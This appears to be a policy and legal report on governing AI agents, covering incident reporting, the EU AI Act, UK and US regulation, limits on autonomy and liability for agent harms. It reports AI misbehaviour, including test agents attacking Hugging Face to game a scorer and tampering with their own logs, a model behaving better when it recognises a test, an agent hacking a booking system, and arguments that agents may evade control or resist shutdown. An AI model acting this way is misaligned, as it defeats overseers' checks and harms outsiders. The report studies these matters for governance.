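The inquiry also corrected the public account of the attack. OpenAI first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make it accept those answers as legitimate. A developer who believed the first account might have focused on hiding the answers better, which wouldn't have solved the problem.

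This finding makes the report valuable, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about its terms. Even without editing a report, a company can protect itself by choosing which weeks the investigators study.

For that reason, some critics want investigators of AI incidents to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. The board decides what to examine, can demand records and testimony, and publishes its own conclusions. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts but can't edit the findings. An AI equivalent would also need a rule for preserving models. OpenAI said it had encrypted the main model and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also prevented outsiders from rerunning the incident.

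### Which reports does the law require?

Unlike a plane crash, which is public, an agent's escape may be something only the developer knows about. Several laws now require incident reports, though they were written mostly with severe harm in mind.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
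| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations responsible for personal data | Breaches that put people at risk | 72 hours |

California's definition covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen models or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, but some agents tampered with records of their own actions, so whether California's law covers the attack depends largely on how one judges the risk of catastrophe.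 The attack is clearly a control incident under the US agencies' voluntary definition.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for an initial report, such as two days for disrupted infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how far these duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The Act has a separate reporting duty, with its own deadlines, for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants.

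The data protection rule applies whether a person or an agent caused the breach, but it is the organisation responsible for the data that must notify the authorities. An organisation harmed by an agent may therefore have to report an incident that the agent's developer does not have to disclose.

No US federal law generally requires developers to report control incidents. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* includes a proposal that would have them notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security. It warns that a narrow definition of these incidents would miss real threats, while a broad one would create unnecessary work. A company could set a different threshold for each audience, logging every near-miss, sending the serious ones to an authority, and publishing a smaller number in detail.

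### Security, trade secrets and the incentive not to look

Publishing the details of an incident can help attackers. OpenAI's agents escaped partly through a previously unknown software flaw, and a detailed account would have been dangerous before someone fixed it. That risk is a reason to delay publication, but a weak reason to withhold the details permanently. Hugging Face published a technical report with code and evidence on 29 July, less than two weeks after it disclosed the attack.

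Trade secrets are harder to handle because they stay sensitive after a flaw is fixed. A model's training data may be commercially valuable and also the best evidence of why the model misbehaved. Letting investigators work inside the company, as OpenAI did, is a reasonable compromise if they can examine whatever they consider relevant and say publicly when the company has removed something important. Readers can then at least judge how much the secrecy matters.

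A more basic problem is that companies have an incentive not to look for incidents. Suppose one company's agents cause 50 incidents a year and its monitors catch 80% of them, while a competitor's agents cause 100 and its monitors catch 10%. The first company would report 40 incidents and the competitor 10. A customer or regulator who compared only these totals would prefer the company with twice as many actual incidents. A stricter duty to report known incidents could make this worse by giving companies more reason not to detect them.

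Companies could publish the number of incidents, how much of their agents' activity they monitor, and what share of planted attacks the monitors catch. An outside auditor could check these figures without publishing the details of any attack. Staff also need a way to report problems their employer would rather not investigate. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments create disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers at AI developers.

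NASA runs a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, and the US aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI agents could encourage companies to report near-misses, but it shouldn't let a company escape responsibility for harming others by reporting promptly.

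## What do laws and regulators require, and what limits are proposed?

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions that some AI systems must meet before anyone sells or uses them. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before agents built on language models were in wide use, and it became law in August 2024. It applies to companies anywhere in the world if they sell AI systems in the EU or people use the systems' output there.

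Most agents fit the Act's definition of an AI system, but most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this approach is poorly suited to agents.

### When does an agent count as high-risk?

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice.

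Suppose the small hotel in Lisbon buys an office agent to answer guests' emails, a use that isn't on the list. A few months later, the owner asks the same agent to rank 80 applicants for a reception job. Recruitment is on the list, so the new use is high-risk even though nobody has changed the software.

How the vendor describes its product determines who has to meet the requirements. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. An agent advertised for "any office task" would still count as high-risk if the vendor only added a line to its terms excluding recruitment.

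If the vendor has properly excluded recruitment, the hotel can become the system's legal provider by changing the system's purpose. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. A small hotel could therefore become responsible for a system it cannot test properly.

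Other cases are harder to classify. In a study of 106 uses of AI, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's staff on the job counts as part of a "vocational training institution". Providers usually make this judgement themselves, without a regulator's approval.

The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. In June 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. A main reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Until the duties take effect, the hotel can have its agent rank applicants without meeting them, although data protection and discrimination law already apply.

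### Who has to do what?

| Role under the Act | In the hotel example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that developed the underlying model | Inform companies that build on the model; assess and reduce systemic risks if the model is among the most advanced |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The agent's vendor, or the hotel if it changes the agent's purpose | Manage risks, test the system, and design it so that people can oversee it |
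| Deployer of a high-risk system | The hotel | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, and suspend use if serious risks appear |
| Supplier of a tool | The company behind the hotel's calendar software | Mostly whatever its contract with the system's provider requires |

The duties on model developers already apply. Systemic risks are dangers from the most advanced models that could have large effects across the EU and spread through the many products built on those models. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties, and regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the law. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta.

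Under the code, developers of these models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have to test how a model behaves with tools and over a series of actions, as well as how it answers single questions. They must also consider whether the model can evade oversight or collude with other AI systems. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or hold it back until they have added safeguards and assessed it again.

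These rules fit agents better than the high-risk list does, because a dangerous ability can matter whatever the product is for. But the code lets developers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate. It mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents but doesn't require them, and it gives almost no guidance on stopping an agent.

### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override its output. The system must also have a stop button or similar control that halts it in "a safe state".

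This would work reasonably well for ranking applicants, because the owner can read the applications and ignore the agent's order. It would work less well if the agent also wrote to the applicants, because stopping it after it has sent 75 rejections doesn't bring back the candidates who have accepted other jobs.

Gardhouse and colleagues also read the Act as requiring the provider to specify oversight measures without clearly requiring the hotel to carry them out. This is debatable, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. The hotel does clearly have to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. That would have helped in the Polish job centres described earlier, but it doesn't prevent automation bias.

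The vendor must help the hotel interpret the agent's output and detect failures, which requires detailed knowledge of the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues think the information that model developers are required to share isn't detailed enough for this.

### Three criticisms of the Act, and some answers

Their first general criticism is that the Act regulates models and systems as though they were finished products with stable risks. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which can all change after the sale.

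A defender of the Act could reply that its high-risk list is based on what people use a system for, not how it works. The hotel's agent became high-risk as soon as the owner had it rank applicants. This answers the criticism when an agent's use changes, but not when only its powers do. Connecting the email agent to the hotel's bank account would let it do far more damage, yet paying a hotel's bills isn't a listed use.

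California and New York base the strictest duties in their AI laws on the developer's characteristics instead of a system's intended use. This avoids some of the difficulty of classifying agents. But both laws concentrate on large developers, so they may miss a highly capable agent from a small company.

The second criticism is that responsibility is split among several companies. If the agent ranks applicants unfairly, the cause could be the model, the vendor's instructions, the hotel's request or a tool that extracts text from CVs. Each company sees only part of the system, and those that supply the tools mostly fall outside the Act's categories.

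The Act didn't create this problem, and its defenders can point out that it at least requires each of the main parties to share information. The criticism is stronger when agents from different companies interact, because no single company has the information needed to understand what happened. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest using the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to pool the information regulators already collect.

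Their third criticism is that regulators get most of their information before a system goes on sale, and only periodic updates afterwards. The Act's defenders can fairly reply that, on paper, it requires providers to manage risks throughout a high-risk system's life and monitor it after sale. It also lets authorities inspect premises without warning, demand documents and datasets, and sometimes examine source code.

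It is less certain that they have enough people to use these powers. In late 2025, the AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work, including units that promote AI. METR had 30, but it focuses on a much narrower set of risks from agents. Senior technical jobs at the AI Office paid between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that better drafting alone can't fix this. Paying for more specialists would help even if the EU made no further amendments to the Act.

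The Act's high-risk duties haven't taken effect, so both the criticisms and the replies concern its written requirements. Nobody yet knows how well those duties will work for agents.

### The UK: existing law, applied by several regulators

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so regulators apply laws that mostly predate agents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, has said it doesn't plan extra rules for AI, because existing ones already reduce many of the risks. It wants to leave firms room to adapt as the technology changes.

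The FCA coordinates its work with three other regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority deals with competition and consumer law, the Information Commission (ICO) with personal data, and Ofcom with communications and online safety. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single shopping agent could concern all four.

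On 30 October 2026, the four regulators published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes what each regulator is doing and how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November, the regulators wrote to ministers, setting out what they expect of companies launching such products, according to a DRCF notice (2026).

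*Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's complaint that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore welcomes the regulators' firmness but criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Consumer law wasn't written for an agent that applies for someone's benefits, which can do more harm than one that buys the wrong shoes.

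#### The FCA's guidance

The most concrete guidance is the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) says the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that not only give information but also move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions.

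The developer of an agent that only compares sofas for customers probably doesn't need the FCA's permission. If an update lets the agent arrange a loan to pay for the sofa, the developer may be acting as a credit broker, which can require authorisation. Calling itself a technology provider won't exempt it. The FCA also plans to keep assessing these products as they change.

Banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for the agents they use, even if another company built them. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and how they would control it in real time. They should also prepare to deal with customers' own agents. A bank would need to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions.

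This approach partly avoids the first criticism of the AI Act, because the duties depend on what an agent does. An email agent that gains access to a bank account could bring its developer under financial regulation without anyone classifying the agent as high-risk AI. But the approach works only where a regulator already supervises the activity, and Parliament decides which activities regulators supervise.

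#### Personal data

In October 2026, the ICO reported that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. Neely (2026) stresses in *AI agents* that these were enquiries, not findings of wrongdoing. The ICO also began collecting evidence for a statutory code on agents. It acknowledged that the way developers train large models makes complying with data protection law technically difficult, and said it was raising the problem with the government.

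Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme when it launched its Muse agent in the UK, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The scheme is meant to let the regulator examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. This is close to the continuing oversight Gardhouse and colleagues want, but it covers one company that chose to take part.

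Some businesses worry that regulators will act too early. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and other financial firms, argued that new rules or guidance should address specific points of uncertainty, to avoid slowing beneficial uses. The FCA's guidance is largely consistent with this, as it explains when existing rules apply. Firms still have to make difficult decisions, such as what counts as enough control over an agent that a supplier can update overnight.

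### Proposals in the US Congress

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

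By early December, Congress had a revised version of that bill and two other major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws, and none of them has passed.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | How it bears on agents |
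|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations could reveal dangerous behaviour, but developers would have no fixed standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Could keep a dangerous model out of products, but could miss harm during internal tests |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Could cover agents that developers are still testing |

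The difference between the last two matters because the July attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI. A regulator that stepped in only when a company wanted to release a model might have been too late. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing the early warnings and responding to them, provided they could see the relevant records and had the authority to act.

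These proposals mainly cover developers and their most advanced models, so they would do little for a hotel that gives an ordinary agent too much access to its bank account. A separate package from Senator Mark Warner covers consumer agents, according to *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026). For now, organisations that deploy agents depend more on general law and on advice such as the security guidance that the US agency CISA and five allied countries' agencies published in May 2026. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* calls this the first multinational guidance aimed at agents.

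### China

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services that produce text, images and other content for the public in mainland China, and make providers responsible for that content. A consumer agent that writes messages could fall under these rules, but they don't apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI only internally. The rules also focus on what a system generates, while much of the risk from an agent comes from its actions, such as payments and deletions.

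On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reports in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could deal with changes after release, which critics think the EU's AI Act handles poorly. They will help more if they cover an agent's tools and permissions as well as its model.

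### Should the law limit autonomy itself?

Most of these rules allow an agent any degree of autonomy if the company manages the risks. Some researchers think certain agents are too dangerous to build.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made this case in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), which appeared in the journal Science. Noam Kolt also co-wrote the analysis of the AI Act. They are concerned with agents that plan over long periods, especially those that learn through reinforcement learning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

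1. An agent that maximises its reward over a long period can do better if nobody is able to interfere with that reward.
2. A sufficiently capable agent might therefore evade human control, even though nobody gave it that goal.
3. Testing can't reliably rule this out. An agent that recognises a test may behave well until it is over, while a test that gives it a real chance to escape is itself dangerous.

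They conclude that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

Events since 2024 support parts of the argument. At least one Claude model seems to behave better when it recognises a test, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a test can harm outsiders. But the agents in that attack were trying to get a better score, which is far from a long-term plan to escape human control. Tests have also revealed much dangerous behaviour in current models. The third step is therefore more convincing for much more capable agents than for the ones companies use today.

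Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues make the simpler argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people increase as people hand over more control. Their scale of autonomy begins with software in which the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses tools and decides whether to continue, and at the top it can write and run new code. They see benefits at the lower levels but think the risks outweigh the benefits at the top.

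One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument against letting software launch missiles by itself, but it is less relevant to software that can write its own code for a low-risk task such as sorting a spreadsheet.

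On 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

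#### What would be lost?

One objection is that limits on autonomy would make agents much less useful. An agent that can work overnight is less useful if it must wait for someone to wake up. But the loss depends on the limit. As in the earlier invoice example, requiring approval for a few costly actions would lose little, while requiring it for every action would remove most of the benefit.

A badly designed limit could also make agents less safe. If a law defined human control as a person approving every action, companies might replace good automated checks with human reviewers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Keeping humans in control should therefore mean that people set the limits and can change or stop the system, even if they don't make each decision.

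#### Where would the line go?

The proposals also have to define the agents they would forbid. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs appears to rank at the top, even if it works in a sandbox and can't reach anything important. An agent that can only use a fixed payment tool ranks lower, though it could empty a company's account.

UK regulators use a different scale. The law firm Ashurst lists the scale's five levels as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor, and notes that in March 2026 the regulators regarded the last two as largely theoretical. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* found that most agents then in use needed close supervision and handled only a few steps. So full autonomy barely exists on this scale, even though it is common among programmers on the other one.

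Cohen and colleagues' focus on long-term planning has a similar problem, since a law would have to specify how long is too long. Suppose it banned agents that can complete tasks lasting a working month. The Information reported that recent models can complete tasks lasting a working week, about a quarter of that limit. If the length of tasks they can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach the limit in just over seven months. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Regulators would need to be able to revise any limit based on capability quickly.

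#### Could anyone enforce it?

A limit on autonomy is hard to check from outside. A company can remove an approval requirement by changing one setting in the harness, and anyone can connect a downloaded model to new tools. Controlling the resources needed for training, as Cohen and colleagues propose, is more practical because the largest training runs need expensive chips and data centres. But it wouldn't stop people from giving existing models more autonomy. One country's limit could also push development abroad, which is a good reason for Burnham to seek an international agreement. Countries that agree humans must keep control would still need inspections to find companies that break this principle.

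For agents that companies already use, it is easier to restrict particular actions than autonomy in general. A regulator can check whether an agent opened a credit account without permission, and a bank can refuse the transaction. Neither has to decide whether the agent was an operator or an autonomous actor. Such restrictions wouldn't be enough for the agents that worry Cohen and colleagues, because a sufficiently capable agent might find a way around them. Limits on development make more sense for those agents, even if the first definition is crude.

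## Who is liable when an agent causes harm?

Suppose a furniture maker has built a purchasing agent on an AI developer's model. The company needs 200 sheets of plywood at £30 each, and its agent asks a supplier's sales agent for "200 units". The supplier sells plywood in pallets of 50 sheets, so the sales agent prepares an order for 200 pallets, or 10,000 sheets. The purchasing agent confirms it, and the supplier cuts every sheet to size before anyone notices. The bill is £300,000 instead of £6,000. The furniture maker recovers £94,000 by selling the sheets it can't use, which leaves it with a loss of £200,000.

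No court can make either AI agent pay, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and owns nothing. The furniture maker, the supplier, the developer or their insurers have to bear the loss.

### Is the order binding?

A company generally can't escape an order just because software placed it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange broke its contract with a trader by cancelling the trader's profitable trades, which computer programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. One side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it. Nobody had been watching these trades, so the court looked at what the trader's programmer had known and found no knowledge of a mistake.

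This approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer probably didn't consider plywood when building it.

The furniture maker could also argue that the companies never reached an agreement, because one meant sheets and the other meant pallets. Courts usually ask how a reasonable person would have understood the messages. If the supplier's catalogue clearly defined a unit as a pallet, the furniture maker would probably have to pay.

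A secret spending limit might not protect the furniture maker either. An agent has actual authority to do what its principal has allowed, and apparent authority to do what the principal's conduct leads outsiders to believe is allowed. If the furniture maker gave its agent a trading account with no visible limit, the supplier could argue that it was entitled to rely on the order. FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, says it is not yet settled how consumers' agents affect consent, for example when only the agent has seen a shop's terms.

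### What agency law offers

Agency law is the set of rules for people who act on behalf of others, such as company directors and lawyers. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it to analyse AI agents, without claiming that software is an agent in the legal sense. Three of the problems Kolt discusses appear in the plywood order:

- Information: a human agent must tell the principal about facts the principal would want to know. A human buyer would be expected to mention a £300,000 bill. This duty is harder to apply to an AI agent because researchers can't reliably establish what it "knows".
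- Authority: a human agent must interpret instructions reasonably, and sometimes has to ask what the principal meant. An order 50 times larger than the company needs is a good reason to ask.
- Loyalty: a human agent must put the principal's interests first. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but the company that built it does. A purchasing agent could favour suppliers that pay its developer a commission, and its user might never find out.

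Human agents can't normally pass their work to someone else unless the principal has agreed or there is an emergency. A similar rule could limit when an AI agent may start sub-agents.

Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that computer scientists have studied incomplete instructions closely but paid much less attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with. An agent that served a furniture maker perfectly could still treat a supplier unfairly.

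### Where the comparison with people fails

A human buyer who ordered 9,800 unwanted sheets might lose a bonus or a job, and that fear makes people careful. AI agents don't respond to fines or disgrace in the same way. A developer could try to train an agent to value its own money, but the agent might then put its own money ahead of its principal's. As Kolt notes, this would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to control. Similarly, an agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

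Punishment is also a poor remedy for incompetence. The purchasing agent made its mistake because it missed an ambiguous word, not because it was lazy or greedy, and a penalty wouldn't make it better at noticing the next one.

Agency law could even reward bad supervision. A principal's liability for an agent often depends on how much control the principal has, so a company might reduce its liability by controlling its AI agent less. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. By the first test, the furniture maker and the supplier look more responsible than the developer, because the furniture maker could have set a spending limit and the supplier could have made its agent write "pallets".

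### Negligence and foreseeability

To win a negligence claim, the furniture maker would have to show that another company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a foreseeable kind of harm. If the furniture maker was also careless, it could recover less.

US courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The earlier calculation for deciding which payments need approval is similar. Suppose a manager could check all the furniture maker's large orders for £75 a year, and the checks would catch a £200,000 mistake that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is £2,000 a year, so skipping the checks would be negligent.

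A Canadian tribunal applied negligence law to a chatbot's mistake in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The chatbot only answered questions, but the tribunal's reasoning seems to apply at least as well to agents that take actions.

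Unpredictable behaviour makes it harder to judge which harms were foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted this exact conversation about plywood, for example. Kolt doubts that liability should be limited to foreseeable harm when agents are so hard to predict, because companies could then escape liability for their agents' strangest actions.

Courts usually require only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, so the problem is less serious than it sounds. Any company that lets an agent buy things can foresee that it might buy too much. The test is harder to meet when an agent does something far outside its task. A company that used an agent to order plywood might not have foreseen that it would break into the supplier's computers, though published reports of similar incidents make that excuse weaker every year.

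*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which includes checking that the agent stays within its limits and keeping logs good enough for an investigation. Courts would use these logs to find where the agent departed from its authorised task. Kolt warns that if courts held specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might stop making specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

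### Liability without fault

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies a core dispute over whether companies should pay for all the harm their agents cause, or only when they were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable precautions.

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. A victim doesn't have to investigate the company's testing, and a company that profits from a risky activity bears its costs. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would place this liability on whoever runs the model, so companies couldn't avoid it by using an open model. But a careful small business could owe a ruinous sum for a flaw it had no way to find. Strict liability is more appropriate for harm to outsiders than for harm to someone who chose to rely on the agent, a distinction Herbosch (2025)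 also draws in *Liability for AI Agents*.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless driving on a delivery. Applying it to AI agents would prevent a company from escaping liability by replacing its staff with software. However, courts would need a way to decide whether software had committed a wrong and whether the act was part of its job. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. It seems harsh to hold that user liable as if he were an employer, since the agent's developer probably had a better chance of preventing the hack.

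Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. An article in Lawfare argues that developers are usually best placed to make agents safer, because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost across their customers. But defects in agents are hard to define. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 10,000 orders and a typical human buyer makes two, it isn't obvious that the agent is defective. The deployer may also have caused the problem by giving a sound model bad instructions or too much access.

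Vicarious liability seems to be the best default when a business's agent harms outsiders, because the business chose to use the agent and can limit what it does. Product liability would then help when the developer was responsible for the underlying fault.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU has adopted strict liability for software, though it doesn't yet apply. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government still hadn't introduced a bill in parliament five days before the rules were due to start.

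Suppose a family buys an agent to organise its photographs, and the agent deletes them all. The directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for work, so the family could claim compensation from the agent's manufacturer. It could also claim from the developer of the agent's model if the model was a defective component.

The family would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can challenge any of these presumptions.

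The manufacturer can't avoid liability towards the family through its terms of sale. It also remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to provide necessary safety updates. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. Developers who tried to use this defence for unpredictable behaviour would find it hard to argue that nobody knew language models make mistakes.

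The directive wouldn't help the furniture maker, because only individuals can claim and it excludes property used solely for work. Even a consumer whose agent bought too much plywood would probably have no claim, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not wasted money.

### The gap around model developers

Rossini wrote in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (December 2026) that essential gaps in liability remain, "especially for AI model developers". The plywood case shows why developers can be hard to hold liable. The furniture maker has a contract with the developer, but software contracts commonly cap what the seller must pay. The supplier may have no contract with the developer, and negligence law often doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses. The developer can also argue that it didn't choose the agent's tools or spending limit. That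 argument is weaker when the developer runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

A pending US case may make it easier to hold software vendors liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer, but in 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025, the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Darrow's *The Agentic Liability Shift* highlights the use of "disparate impact", a theory that lets the applicants rely on the software's unequal effects without proving that anyone intended them. These rulings don't establish that Workday discriminated, and they concern employment law, so they may not help companies seeking compensation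 for other kinds of harm.

Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has prevented companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts say existing US law may not cover rogue agents. The EU also has a gap, because the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault. Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

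### What insurers exclude and offer

A business's ordinary insurance may not cover its agents, because some insurers have begun to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and directors' decisions. In Germany, the press release *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) urges insurance brokers to check existing policies because the new product liability law could leave businesses with gaps in their cover.

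Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, insures companies against losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy might not cover the plywood order. If the agent normally makes one serious mistake in 10,000 orders, a single bad order doesn't show that its performance has declined.

Insurers could encourage safety by charging less for agents with spending limits and good logs. To set those prices they need data on how often agents fail, which companies rarely publish. Insurers also worry about correlated losses. If 1,000 customers use the same model, one faulty update could lead to 1,000 claims on the same day.

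### Does liability make companies careful?

Supporters of liability say it will create a "race to the top" on safety, because safer companies will pay less compensation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* compares these supporters with earlier reformers of injury law and accepts that their argument has some merit.

Liability gives a supplier less incentive to prevent harm when the supplier is less likely to have to pay for it. Suppose a supplier could spend £60,000 on a safeguard that would prevent a £200,000 loss to a customer. The safeguard is worthwhile overall, but if the customer has only a 20% chance of proving its case, the supplier expects to pay £40,000 and saves money by leaving the safeguard out. The incentive also fails when the possible harm is larger than everything the company owns.

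Proof is especially hard when several agents were involved. The furniture maker has its own agent's log but may need a court order to see the supplier's. Even with both logs, each company can blame the other's agent.

Rerunning the order, as in the coat example, could help. Suppose the purchasing agent confirms the order in 60 of 200 runs with the original message, but in only 2 of 200 when "200 units" is changed to "200 pallets of 50 sheets". The unclear wording accounts for at least 58 of the 60 confirmations, or about 97%, well above the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". This doesn't clear the purchasing agent, though, because a better one might have asked what a unit was. Both agents contributed to the loss, and the court would still have to divide the blame between them.

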